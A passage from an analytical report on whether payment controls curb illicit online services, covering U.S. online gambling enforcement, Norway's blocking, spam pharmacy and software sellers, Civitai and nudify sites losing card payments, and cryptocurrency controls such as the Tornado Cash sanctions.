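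The Act had its largest early effect long before any of these rules existed. Before Bush signed it, PartyGaming, which owned the leading poker site PartyPoker, announced that it would stop taking American players. Those players brought in 75 percent of its revenue, according to InterGame's *Consolation in consolidation*. Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker Bets $105 Million on Return to U.S* reports that every other publicly traded online gambling company followed, and that their shares lost $8 billion in value in one day.

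Private companies, including PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker, stayed in the U.S. market. Absolute Poker said in a press release that "the U.S. Congress has no control over" its payment transactions. Listed companies had much less freedom to take this legal risk because they had to answer to outside shareholders and a stock exchange.

The departures show up in traffic data from the measurement firm Nielsen. American traffic to ten popular gambling sites fell by 56 percent between September and October 2006, according to MediaPost's *President Signs Bill; Internet Gambling Folds in Half*. PartyPoker's audience fell by 67 percent and PokerStars' by 18 percent, while Absolute Poker's grew by 2 percent and Full Tilt's by 42 percent. The October figures include the days before Bush signed the bill, so they may understate the immediate change. But September may have been an unusually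 good month, since PartyPoker's audience was about three times as large as a year earlier and, even after the fall, was slightly above its level of October 2005.

PartyPoker lost far more visitors in October than the sites that stayed gained, so few of its visitors moved to those sites at first. More moved later, and PokerStars went on to become the largest online poker site in the world.

### The indictments of April 15, 2011

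For more than four years the private companies kept taking deposits from Americans, though most American banks and card issuers did not want to process them. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three Largest Internet Poker Companies*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2011) alleged that they did this by fraud. According to prosecutors, payment processors working for PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker set up hundreds of fake online shops, supposedly selling goods such as jewelry and golf balls, and put poker deposits through them. They said this tricked banks into handling billions of dollars, about a third or more of which went to the poker companies as revenue.

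Banks found and closed some of these accounts. By late 2009 they had closed enough that, according to the indictment, the companies and their processors changed strategy and looked for small, financially troubled banks that would process the payments knowingly. SunFirst Bank in Utah allegedly agreed in return for a $10 million investment, which gave a processor and an associate more than 30 percent of the bank. Its vice chairman also received a $20,000 "bonus". Game Developer reports that a former employee of a small Utah bank later told a conference the bank had processed about $200 million for PokerStars and Full Tilt, and at one point made $400,000 a month from it.

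On April 15, 2011, which poker players call "Black Friday", prosecutors unsealed charges against 11 people, including the founders of the three companies. They obtained orders freezing about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, seized five domain names and sued for at least $3 billion.

Garcia (2011), in *Prosecutions turn online poker into a shaky bet*, gives traffic figures from the tracking site PokerScout. In the week before the indictments, an average of more than 77,000 people worldwide were playing for real money at any moment. In the four days after, the average was just over 60,000, a fall of 22 percent. Traffic fell by 24 percent at PokerStars, 49 percent at Full Tilt and 45 percent on the network that included Absolute. These figures are worldwide and only Americans had lost access, so American play must have fallen much more steeply. Card Player, a trade magazine, put the loss at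 about 70 percent of the US market.

Some players moved to sites that still accepted Americans. Traffic on those sites rose within days, though PokerScout's owner called the gains meager compared with the number of people who had stopped playing. After three weeks, traffic on the Merge Network, which still accepted Americans, had risen by 77 percent, according to Vegas Inc.

Seizing the domains did little by itself to stop the companies from operating outside the United States, because all three quickly moved to European web addresses. Within a week, prosecutors agreed to return the American domains to PokerStars and Full Tilt so that they could refund players. In exchange, the U.S. Department of Justice barred the two companies from accepting deposits from American players and required an independent monitor to check that they complied. They could continue to offer poker for money in other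 countries.

### Separating payment rules from prosecution

| Event | Measure | Before | After | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card issuers block gambling, 2000–2002 | Expected world revenue for 2003 (GAO) | $5.0 billion | $4.2 billion | A forecast |
| Congress passes the Act, 2006 | US traffic to ten sites, September to October (MediaPost) | 100 | 44 | Listed companies left before banks had new rules |
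| Indictments, April 2011 | Poker players online worldwide (Garcia) | 77,000 | 60,000 | Covers only a few days |
| 2006 to 2012 | US spending on offshore or unlicensed sites (Statista, Game Developer) | $6 billion | $2.6 billion | Estimates spanning both the Act and the indictments |

The Act's banking rules cannot have caused the fall in 2006, because regulators had not yet written them. Fear of prosecution is the more likely cause. Over the next four years, banks' reluctance made serving Americans harder and more expensive, but three companies still collected billions. Then, on a single day in April 2011, the authorities charged the owners, froze the accounts and seized the domains, and American traffic to the largest sites collapsed. On this evidence, prosecution had a much larger effect than payment rules.

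The payment controls still contributed to the prosecution. Because banks refused to handle poker deposits, the companies allegedly had to lie to them, which is a far more serious offense than taking bets. Conspiracy to commit bank and wire fraud carried a maximum of 30 years in prison, compared with five for each count under the 2006 Act. The closures also pushed the companies from many disposable accounts toward a few small American banks, whose officers could be questioned and charged. A payment control can therefore be useful even when operators get around it, if someone is prepared to investigate how they do so. This approach would help much less against an anonymous AI operator with no frozen accounts worth defending.

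The reduction was large, but it is uncertain how much of it has lasted. H2 Gambling Capital's estimates fell from $6 billion in 2006 to $2.6 billion in 2012. In August 2025 the American Gaming Association, an industry group, said Americans were losing $5 billion a year to offshore sportsbooks and illegal bookmakers. *'Completely Made Up Numbers'*, an article about that estimate, explains that offshore operators do not share their data and that licensed companies use such figures to lobby for more legal betting. The 2012 and 2025 figures also cover different kinds of gambling, so they are not directly comparable. *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says* describes an unlicensed market growing faster than the licensed one. States have asked for another federal crackdown like the one in 2011, but there has not been one.

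### Norway adds blocking to a payment ban

Norway's law is simpler for a bank to apply because the bank does not have to work out which of 50 states' laws governs a bet. Only operators with a national license or permission may offer gambling there, and banks and payment companies may not handle gambling transactions for any other operator. But a bank still has to recognize the operator behind a payment, and the Norwegian Gambling Authority acknowledges that some operators try to get around the ban. Norway has also used daily fines against operators, and since January 2025 the authority has been able to order internet providers to block gambling sites.

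The authority checks each site for signs that it is aimed at Norwegians, such as the Norwegian language, prices in kroner, local customer service and advertising in Norwegian media. A site cannot avoid a block just by switching to English. An attempt to evade the payment ban also counts against a site, so a bank's discovery of disguised payments could help justify a block.

The authority began by writing to nearly 50 companies in autumn 2024 to warn them that it might block about 100 of their sites. Several shut out Norwegian users or changed their sites to comply with the law. On March 24, 2025 the authority ordered providers to block 57 sites belonging to 23 companies. Two months later it gave notice that it might block another 62 sites owned by the same companies, and in June it ordered blocks on 47 of those. A later round covered 134 more sites. The authority's timeline misprints the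 year of that round, which was probably February 2026.

The second round suggests that companies can keep pursuing Norwegian customers after losing their first sites, though the timeline doesn't show whether the later sites were new. The growing totals are equally consistent with Norwegians gambling less on foreign sites and with operators opening new sites as fast as the authority lists them. Even a confirmed fall in foreign gambling would be hard to attribute to the payment ban, because the fines, warnings and blocks overlapped with it. The clearest effect is on companies that changed their behavior after receiving a letter. Like the publicly traded companies in 2006, they had identifiable owners and something to lose.

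### Following the money from spam

Gambling data cover whole markets and rarely show what happens to a single merchant after its bank closes its account. The best evidence on that comes from researchers who bought counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines advertised through spam.

Most of these goods came from affiliate programs. A program supplied the products, website templates and card processing. Independent advertisers sent the spam and typically kept about 40 percent of each sale. A program might have thousands of web addresses, but these usually all led to the same few payment accounts.

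Several of the researchers had first mapped this business in a 2011 study. They linked about 69,000 domains to 45 programs selling medicines, software and replica goods, then tried to buy something from each major program, making 120 attempts with prepaid Visa cards. Their card issuer told them which bank had requested each payment. The 76 authorized purchases used only 13 acquiring banks. After weighting the programs by the amount of spam they generated, the researchers found that three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the goods advertised.

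Domain registration was also fairly concentrated, with one Russian registrar responsible for almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. However, a seller could buy a replacement domain for under a dollar. The researchers found no payment company that would open an account for such a business in less than five days. Going directly to a bank took days or weeks and involved checks by several companies. They concluded that payment was the hardest part of the business to replace, although nobody had yet tested this by closing the accounts.

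Visa and Mastercard's contracts with banks prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country (Krebs on Security, 2012). A brand owner can therefore make a test purchase and complain to the network, which passes the complaint to the merchant's bank with a warning about fines. The bank must stop the sales unless it disputes the complaint. An American software company can use this procedure to get a merchant's account in Latvia closed without going to a Latvian court.

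In November 2011 a large software company began systematically complaining about the accounts of every major software program. It also watched for new accounts and complained about those. Savage (2013), a presentation by one of the researchers, identifies the company as Microsoft.

Over about two years, McCoy and colleagues made 676 attempts to buy from 40 programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. Of these attempts, 429 succeeded, and the payments went through 30 acquiring banks. The researchers also had data on about 170 complaints, and in all but a handful of cases the account disappeared within 30 days.

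To see what the programs did next, the researchers compared accounts that went out of use after a complaint with those that did so for other reasons.

| Next purchase from the same program | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove programs away from their banks. They had much less effect on whether a program could take cards at all, as the nearly equal shares in the last row show. The difference was larger for software alone, where no later purchase succeeded after 6 of 16 complaints, or for 8 of 44 accounts without a complaint. These numbers are small. Some programs had learned to recognize test buyers, so a failed purchase does not always mean that real customers could not pay.

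The stronger evidence that Microsoft's campaign worked comes from the sellers. One program, OEMPay, told its advertisers in late November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programs had closed, though at least two stayed open by removing Microsoft's products. No other company whose software they sold had complained, so their banks kept the accounts open. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless describe the trade in counterfeit software paid for by card as decimated, and attribute this to a campaign that covered every program and pursued each replacement account. Complaints about medicines were less comprehensive and had weaker effects.

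A seller whose accounts each last 30 days and take five days to replace could still accept cards 86 percent of the time, and that interruption alone would not ruin many businesses. But sellers also lost money. Banks commonly hold back 10 percent of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A program with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held at its bank, and could lose all of it when the account closed. High-risk merchants also pay processing fees of 10 percent or more, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. A small AI service with a few weeks of sales would have much less money at stake.

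The surviving programs adapted, in part by miscoding their sales. In 2010 close to 90 percent of the medicine purchases had the correct category code. Visa's rules then listed those codes as high-risk, and by 2012 about 70 percent of the most recent purchases had a false code, such as cosmetics or groceries. One program selling software took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Other programs tried to screen out investigators by asking new customers for identity documents, but this also frightened off real buyers. One advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders were going through. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, without success at that time.

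Counterfeit luxury goods were harder to stop through banks, even though the payments were highly concentrated. In 2016 McCoy told NPR that 97 percent of the sales he had traced led to three large Chinese banks, according to WUSF (2016). The banks closed accounts when Visa passed on complaints, but the shops soon reappeared, often at the same web address and with the same bank. According to a McCoy talk listed by USENIX (2016), counterfeiters could by then also buy card processing designed to survive complaints.

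Visa's fines ranged from $5,000 to $200,000 for repeat offenders. In theory, Visa could have barred the banks from signing up merchants, but the banks also brought it a great deal of lawful business and access to the Chinese market. McCoy thought Visa had too much to lose to push them very hard.

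## Payment pressure on AI services

Civitai is a website for sharing AI models that generate images. Visitors can download a model or use it on the site by spending a currency called Buzz. Unlike the spam sellers, Civitai trades openly under its own name, and it is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also hosted thousands of models for generating likenesses of real people, and some users made sexual images with them. In 2025 payment companies pressed Civitai to remove sexual material. It tightened its rules but still lost the ability to accept card payments, and then tightened the rules again.

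### How Civitai lost its card payments

Payment processors began putting pressure on Civitai in January 2025. In a notice to its users that October, Civitai (2025) said the processors had told it to remove all "NSFW" material ("not safe for work", mostly nudity and sex) or lose the ability to take payments. It said better moderation would not have satisfied them. This is Civitai's account of private talks, and the notice does not name the processors.

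Civitai first made a smaller concession. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) dates the change to April 23 and finds that many models built for harmful uses moved to an archive site the next day.

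Civitai lost its card processor despite the concession. On May 20, it told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would leave that Friday. The processor left a day earlier, on May 22, without warning, and customers could no longer use a card to buy Buzz or start a membership. In the days before the cut-off, Civitai had urged them to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz. It promised to accept cryptocurrency and American bank transfers within about a week, and cards again the next month.

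On May 23, Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual AI porn, "at least temporarily" (*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual AI Porn Ecosystem*).

### What the processors wanted and what the law required

Civitai attributed the ban to new AI regulation in the United States and Europe and to its talks with payment companies. Its announcement, quoted by 404 Media, said that removing the models was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to happen that week. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices affect misuse, also attributes the ban to regulation and payment pressure.

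The laws do not explain the timing of Civitai's ban very well. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, four days before the ban. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But platforms had a year to set up the removal process, and the Act covers images, not the models that produce them. The European Union's AI Act requires people to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, but that duty had not yet taken effect. Neither law required Civitai to delete every model of a real person by the end of the week. The laws may still have influenced the ban indirectly, by making payment companies more nervous about the site.

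By Civitai's account, its existing payment processors objected to all adult material, even if it was legal and moderated. The specialist companies that might have replaced them would not continue talks until Civitai removed models of real people. This demand addressed harm much more directly, since it protected people who had never agreed to appear in generated images, but it also covered models of politicians and actors that people used for harmless images. Civitai complied and still went without card payments for months.

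The pressure soon reached Tensor.Art, a competing site for sharing image models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* (2025) reported that on July 11 the site "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and those depicting real celebrities, and that it too cited payment processors. This was a promising sign, since Microsoft's campaign against counterfeit software had worked largely because it covered the alternatives as well as the first target. However, people who give models away don't need a merchant account, and users had already copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

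### How Civitai has fared since

About 29,500 users bought Buzz in April 2025. Civitai reported that only 13,800 did in September, a fall of 53 percent. Between those months, the company tried gift cards and several ways of paying with cryptocurrency. The loss of card payments probably caused most of the fall, but some customers who had bought a large pack of Buzz in May may not have needed more by September, and the stricter rules may have driven others away.

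Use of the site seems to have fallen much less. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), a count by one of Civitai's users, found that people published 12 percent fewer generated images and videos in the first four days of July than in the same days of an average month from March to June. The comparison covers only four days of each month and leaves out anything people kept private. Still, use could plausibly have fallen less than payments, because users could earn some Buzz without paying.

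If the remaining buyers each spent as much as before, Civitai kept about 47 percent of its revenue from Buzz sales. That is more than the hypothetical business in the earlier model needed to stay open. Civitai has not published its costs, but it said in May that it had enough money to last for months, and it survived.

Civitai resumed card payments on October 13, 2025, after 144 days without them, but only on Civitai Green, a separate version of the site without sexual content. Customers there could pay through Stripe. On the main site, users could no longer spend their free Buzz on sexual images. Civitai said this change was essential for taking cards safely, and also expected it to deter people from testing harmful requests for free.

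Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative* says that Civitai extended the separation in April 2026 by moving its full catalog and its adult community to another site, which accepts only cryptocurrency. Sogni competes for Civitai's customers, so its page is weak evidence for the payment terms. But Civitai's own change log, copied in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), confirms that both sites were active in November 2026. Creators can give a model a different title, description and cover on each site, but the model files are the same. An October entry also mentions members who pay by card.

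The payment companies therefore got a site they were willing to serve, and Civitai kept its adult business without them. In October 2025, Civitai also responded to the pressure by announcing plans for software that would let any community run its own version of the site, so that no payment processor or government could shut down all of Civitai.

### Payments on nudify sites

Civitai told its users about its payment problems in some detail. Nudify sites rarely do, so the Institute for Strategic Dialogue had to study their payment problems from the outside. Its researchers found the 181 sites through search engines and links on social media, and checked by hand that each one offered to make sexual images from uploaded photographs. In March 2026 they ran an automated survey of all 181 sites, and 154 responded normally. They then chose 28 with relatively high traffic and followed their payment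 pages to try to identify who would collect the money. They did not generate any images or pay any operators.

The automated survey found Square's name or code on 39 sites, Stripe's on 27, PayPal's on 20, Visa's on 19 and Mastercard's on 14. It also found two smaller processors, SecuPay on two sites and CCBill on one. A detection is weak evidence that a site has a merchant account. Of the 27 Stripe detections, 25 were mentions in the site's content and only two were of Stripe's code. A familiar logo reassures buyers whether or not the card works, and a name can stay on a page long after the processor has closed the account. A search for "Square" might also pick up an option to make square pictures.

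Test purchases like those McCoy and colleagues made from spam sellers could show which banks, if any, still serve nudify sites. The institute did not make any, for good ethical reasons, so its figures do not include this information.

In the card checkouts that the researchers traced to cryptocurrency companies, the card issuer sees only a purchase from the cryptocurrency company, not the site the customer is paying. American card issuers had the same problem when gamblers paid through PayPal, but PayPal was a single company that New York's attorney general could negotiate with.

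Some sites also take cryptocurrency directly. The survey found references to it on 24 sites, 20 of which published a wallet address, roughly the equivalent of an account number. The true number is probably higher, because several processors create a new address for every sale and an automated survey cannot record those. New addresses also make it much harder to block a site by listing its known addresses.

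Telegram Stars, which people buy through the app stores, hide the purpose of a payment in another way. Many nudify bots on Telegram accept only Stars or other in-app payments. Apple and Google prohibit nudify apps, but the payment they process is for Telegram's currency, which people also use for many harmless things.

One busy site recruited people to accept money for it through their personal accounts on payment apps, where each payment looks like a transfer between two individuals.

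| Payment route | What the bank, card company or app store sees | Who could recognize the service |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment to the site | A merchant's name and category | The bank or processor that opened the account |
| Card payment that settles in cryptocurrency | A purchase from a cryptocurrency company | That company, if it checks who receives the coins |
| Cryptocurrency sent directly | At most, an earlier purchase of coins | An exchange where the operator cashes out |
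| Telegram Stars | A purchase of Telegram's currency | Telegram |
| Transfer to a personal account | A payment to an individual | The payment app, if many strangers pay the same person |

In every row after the first, the company that handles the customer's ordinary money can no longer see that the payment is for a nudify site. Telling that company to do more to stop these payments would mostly lead it to refuse lawful purchases of cryptocurrency or Stars. A government would do better to approach whoever can still connect the payment to the service. For Stars, that is only Telegram, which governments have often found difficult to deal with.

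Some operators have made a good deal of money despite using the indirect routes. One site claims to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions to people who referred customers, at up to 40 percent of each sale. If so, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. The site pays the commissions weekly in USDT, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

### Lawful games and the objection to private control

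A payment company that can cut off a nudify site can also cut off legal material. In July 2025 Steam, the largest store for computer games, removed hundreds of games with sexual themes such as incest. Its owner, Valve, adopted a rule against content that might violate the standards of payment processors, card networks or banks. Shortly afterwards Itch.io, a smaller store that many students and independent developers use, hid much of its adult content from search results and removed some games.

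404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* is an interview with Naomi Clark, a game designer who chairs New York University's Game Center. Clark had seen few people defend the games that Steam removed. She objected that nobody knew exactly what was forbidden, so the category could grow to include anything that somebody persuaded a card company to dislike. She was particularly worried about games by gay and transgender developers.

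Itch.io's response shows how this can happen unintentionally. The store has a small team and, Clark believed, had to act quickly or lose its payment processing. So it hid everything marked as sensitive, including games with no sexual content. One was *Consume Me*, an award-winning autobiographical game about a teenager with an eating disorder. Itch.io restored free adult games to its search results about a week later, but developers who wanted to charge for theirs had to wait.

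It was also hard to find out who had made the decision. Mastercard said in August 2025 that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game platforms. Valve replied that Mastercard had spoken to processors and their banks rather than to Valve. According to Valve, the processors had then cited a Mastercard rule about sales that could damage Mastercard's brand. A developer who wants to appeal could therefore go to the store, the processor, the bank or the card network, and each could say that another was responsible.

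Payment pressure continued in September 2026, when pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists for their work, suspended sexual and violent fiction, citing concerns from payment processors. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the suspensions affected even years-old posts.

Defenders of payment controls reply that the contracts are voluntary and that a processor should be able to choose its merchants, because it has to deal with the refunds and fines if one causes trouble. They add that acting quickly protects victims, since a woman whose classmate can download a model of her face cannot wait several years for a new law. Civitai announced its ban three days after telling users that it was about to lose card payments, although journalists had been reporting on the abuse for much longer. 404 Media criticized the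 removal of games from Steam but treats Civitai's case differently, because people used Civitai's models to harm real individuals, whereas the games did not harm any specific person.

This is a strong argument for banning models of real people, but it does little to justify removing all sexual material, which Civitai says it was told to do in January. The argument also makes the contracts sound more voluntary than they are. Civitai says it approached every high-risk processor that would listen, and nine months later it still could not accept cards for adult content. If a few companies can exclude a business from ordinary payments almost everywhere, they should at least say which conduct they prohibit and hear appeals from merchants who think they have been misjudged. They could still act quickly when there is an identifiable victim.

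### How far officials may push

American officials cannot get around these objections by quietly asking payment companies to act for them. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified advertising site that ran many ads for prostitution. Both withdrew within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court found that the sheriff had threatened legal trouble to suppress a site that also carried lawful ads, and ordered him to stop. The order applied only to Dart, so the card companies did not have to resume serving Backpage.

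The Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because it supported gun rights. It said she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that officials may criticize an organization and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not coerce companies in order to punish the organization's views. Vullo could still enforce the law against illegal insurance policies. In 2025 an appeals court ruled her personally immune from the NRA's damages claim, so even a plaintiff with a good case may gain little.

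Both rulings restrict the government but do not stop a payment company from refusing a customer on its own initiative. In its notices, Civitai blamed processors and did not suggest that an official had told the processors to act, so neither ruling would have helped Civitai much.

President Trump's order of August 7, 2025, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, deals with refusals by the banks themselves. It required federal regulators to stop treating "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will bring a bank bad publicity, as a reason to criticize the bank. They also had to look for banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or a lawful business that the bank disfavored for political reasons. Two of the regulators proposed a rule on reputation risk that October.

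The order could help a lawful adult site that a bank rejects out of distaste, if regulators regard that distaste as political, but probably not one rejected because the site's customers often dispute their bills. It gives rejected businesses no right to sue. The brand rule that Valve described belongs to Mastercard, which is not a bank, so a change in how regulators supervise banks would leave the rule in place.

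British law has instead made the service itself illegal. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offense to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, also criminalizes supplying nudification tools. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to order other companies, including payment providers, to stop serving a site that breaks the rules. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue thinks this power might reach companies that help make money from such images, but is unsure whether it covers cryptocurrency providers.

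The new offense may affect payment companies even if no court issues such an order. Under the card networks' rules, a bank that serves a nudify site with British customers could now face the kind of complaint Microsoft made about counterfeit software. Such complaints would work only against sites that still have a merchant account.

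## Cryptocurrency: what could be controlled and what could not

A service that loses its card payments usually tries cryptocurrency first. Civitai's adult site and many nudify sites already rely on it. The effect of a card cut-off on such services therefore depends partly on how well governments can control cryptocurrency. Its designers wanted payments that no company or government could stop, and governments have since been learning which parts of the system they can still control.

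### Where the system depends on companies

A cryptocurrency runs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that thousands of computers copy and check. To pay an AI service $10, a customer buys coins from an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency, and sends them to the service operator's address. Computers called validators add the payment to the record. The operator then sells the coins through another exchange and withdraws the money to a bank account.

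Exchanges are the easiest part of the cryptocurrency system for a government to reach. They need bank accounts, and most rich countries require them to have a license and follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules. An exchange knows who its customer is and can see the address the coins go to next.

Some coins also have an issuer. A stablecoin is a coin that a company promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and backs with reserves such as government bonds. Tether issues the largest, USDT, and Circle issues USDC. Both companies can freeze their coins at any address, which stops the holder from spending them anywhere in the world. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin or ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain, in this way.

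Ethereum also runs programs, called smart contracts, which can hold coins and pay them out under fixed rules. The author of a smart contract can permanently give up the power to change it. Most people use these programs through an ordinary website, with a domain name and a host, and through companies such as Infura and Alchemy that pass their requests to the blockchain. Any of those companies can refuse to serve a user, but the program keeps running.

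### Tornado Cash and the sanctions of August 2022

Anyone who knows a person's Ethereum address can see every payment to and from it. Tornado Cash, which started in 2019, hides the connection between payments. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, into a smart contract that pools it with identical deposits from other people. Each depositor keeps a secret key, and whoever has the key can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. Onlookers can see the deposits and withdrawals but not which ones belong together. If 1,000 people have each deposited 1 ether, any of them could have made a given withdrawal, but a single depositor would have no privacy. In 2020, the developers gave up the power to change the pools.

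On August 8, 2022, the American government sanctioned Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to deal with it. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said people had used the program to launder more than $7 billion, including $455 million that the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team, had stolen. The $7 billion was nearly all the money that had ever passed through Tornado Cash. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, could link only about $1.5 billion to crime. The rest may include money from crimes that Elliptic missed and from people who wanted to keep their savings private.

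*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes the Tornado Cash sanctions as the first US sanctions on a smart contract that runs without anyone holding its users' money. The sanctions also covered the website's address (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions*, 2024), so companies that served the site had a clear reason to stop.

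Intermediaries reacted to the American sanctions on Tornado Cash within days. Its main websites went offline. GitHub removed the developers' code and suspended their accounts. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the sanctioned addresses. Infura and Alchemy refused to serve users whose money came from accounts linked to Tornado Cash, according to The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions*. Some exchanges also blocked transfers of such money. Tether did not freeze the sanctioned addresses, saying that no authority had asked it to. It began freezing every address on the American sanctions list only in December 2023.

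Some of these measures went too far. In September 2022 the Treasury explained that Americans could still publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored a copy. Someone also sent small, unsolicited amounts from Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities, and automatic filters on several websites then flagged the recipients as suspicious. The owner of an address cannot refuse a deposit, so a rule that punishes everyone who receives money from a sanctioned source can punish people who did nothing wrong.

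### What happened to deposits and users

Because the blockchain is public, Brownworth and colleagues were able to collect data on every deposit and withdrawal in Tornado Cash's ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They compared weekly averages before and after the announcement.

| Weekly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
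| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | about 163 | −63% |

Activity fell immediately and was still well below its earlier level when the data ended 16 months later. The price of TORN, a token whose owners vote on how Tornado Cash is run, is some evidence that the sanctions caused this. The price peaked the day before the announcement, so traders do not seem to have expected the news, and it fell by about 60 percent within a few days.

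The study has no comparison group, though, because the sanctions applied to all the pools it compares, whatever their size. Cryptocurrency prices had fallen heavily earlier in 2022, which may have reduced activity even without the sanctions. Dutch police also arrested one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the announcement, and the arrest could have frightened users as much as the sanctions did. The sharp break in August makes it very likely that government action caused most of the fall, but the study cannot separate the effects of the sanctions, the arrest and the loss of the website.

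Having fewer users also reduced privacy for those who remained, because each person's privacy on Tornado Cash depends on other people's deposits. At the new rate, a depositor would have to wait nearly four times as long for the same number of other people to join the pool.

Brownworth and colleagues are more cautious about this because the pools' balances recovered. On average, the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held about 4,300 ether less. They conclude that Tornado Cash remained workable. But the earlier average includes months when the program was new and its pools were small, so exceeding it is weak evidence of recovery. Average weekly withdrawals also exceeded deposits after August 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a full recovery, though a rush to withdraw in the first weeks may explain some of the difference.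 The sanctions seem to have badly reduced the use of Tornado Cash without making it unusable.

### Why the validators did not shut it out

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when validators add it to the blockchain. If they had all refused, the program would have been useless, even though nobody could delete it.

Ethereum adds transactions in batches called blocks. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) explains that the network picks one validator at random every 12 seconds to propose the next block, and that this proposer can leave out any transaction. Most proposers use a finished block from specialist companies called builders. A builder chooses the transactions and submits the block to a relay, which checks it and passes the offer to the proposer. The proposer usually accepts the best offer without seeing the transactions. Builders and relays can therefore filter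 out sanctioned addresses directly, while a proposer can do so by accepting blocks only from relays that filter.

By November 2022, about 80 percent of new Ethereum blocks came through relays that said they followed U.S. sanctions, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. Their filters worked fairly well. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that these relays let through far fewer sanctioned transactions than others did, and that the largest lapses came just after the government updated its sanctions list. When the government added addresses on November 8, 2022, Flashbots, then the largest relay, took two days to update its own list.

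Even so, filtering 80 percent of blocks had little effect on Tornado Cash. A transaction that one proposer leaves out stays in the queue for the next. If a share p of proposers filter, and the network picks them at random, the average number of blocks until one accepts the transaction is 1/(1 − p). With a block every 12 seconds, the average wait is

12 / (1 − p) seconds.

| Share of proposers that filter | Average wait |
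|---|---|
| None | 12 seconds |
| 27% | about 16 seconds |
| 80% | 1 minute |
| 99% | 20 minutes |
| All | The transaction never goes through |

Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* reports that Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, gave the one-minute figure on a developers' call ten days after the sanctions. A minute's delay can be costly for someone bidding in an auction or trying to sell while a price is falling. It hardly matters to someone hiding the source of stolen money, who may be willing to wait days.

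Validators could have gone further by refusing to build on any block that contained a Tornado Cash transaction. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored* pointed out in October 2022 that if a majority had done so, those blocks would have dropped out of the record. But validators that filtered their own blocks still approved other validators' blocks, including those with Tornado Cash transactions. Boss and Bodó (2025) note in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* that a validator that refuses to approve valid blocks risks losing some of the money it has deposited with the network.

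The share of filtered blocks later fell to 27 percent. On August 17, 2023, a federal court in Texas upheld the sanctions, and several large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks were excluding them, according to Brownworth and colleagues. The ruling created no new duty, but it removed some of the doubt about whether the sanctions were legal, which seems to have been enough to change the builders' behavior.

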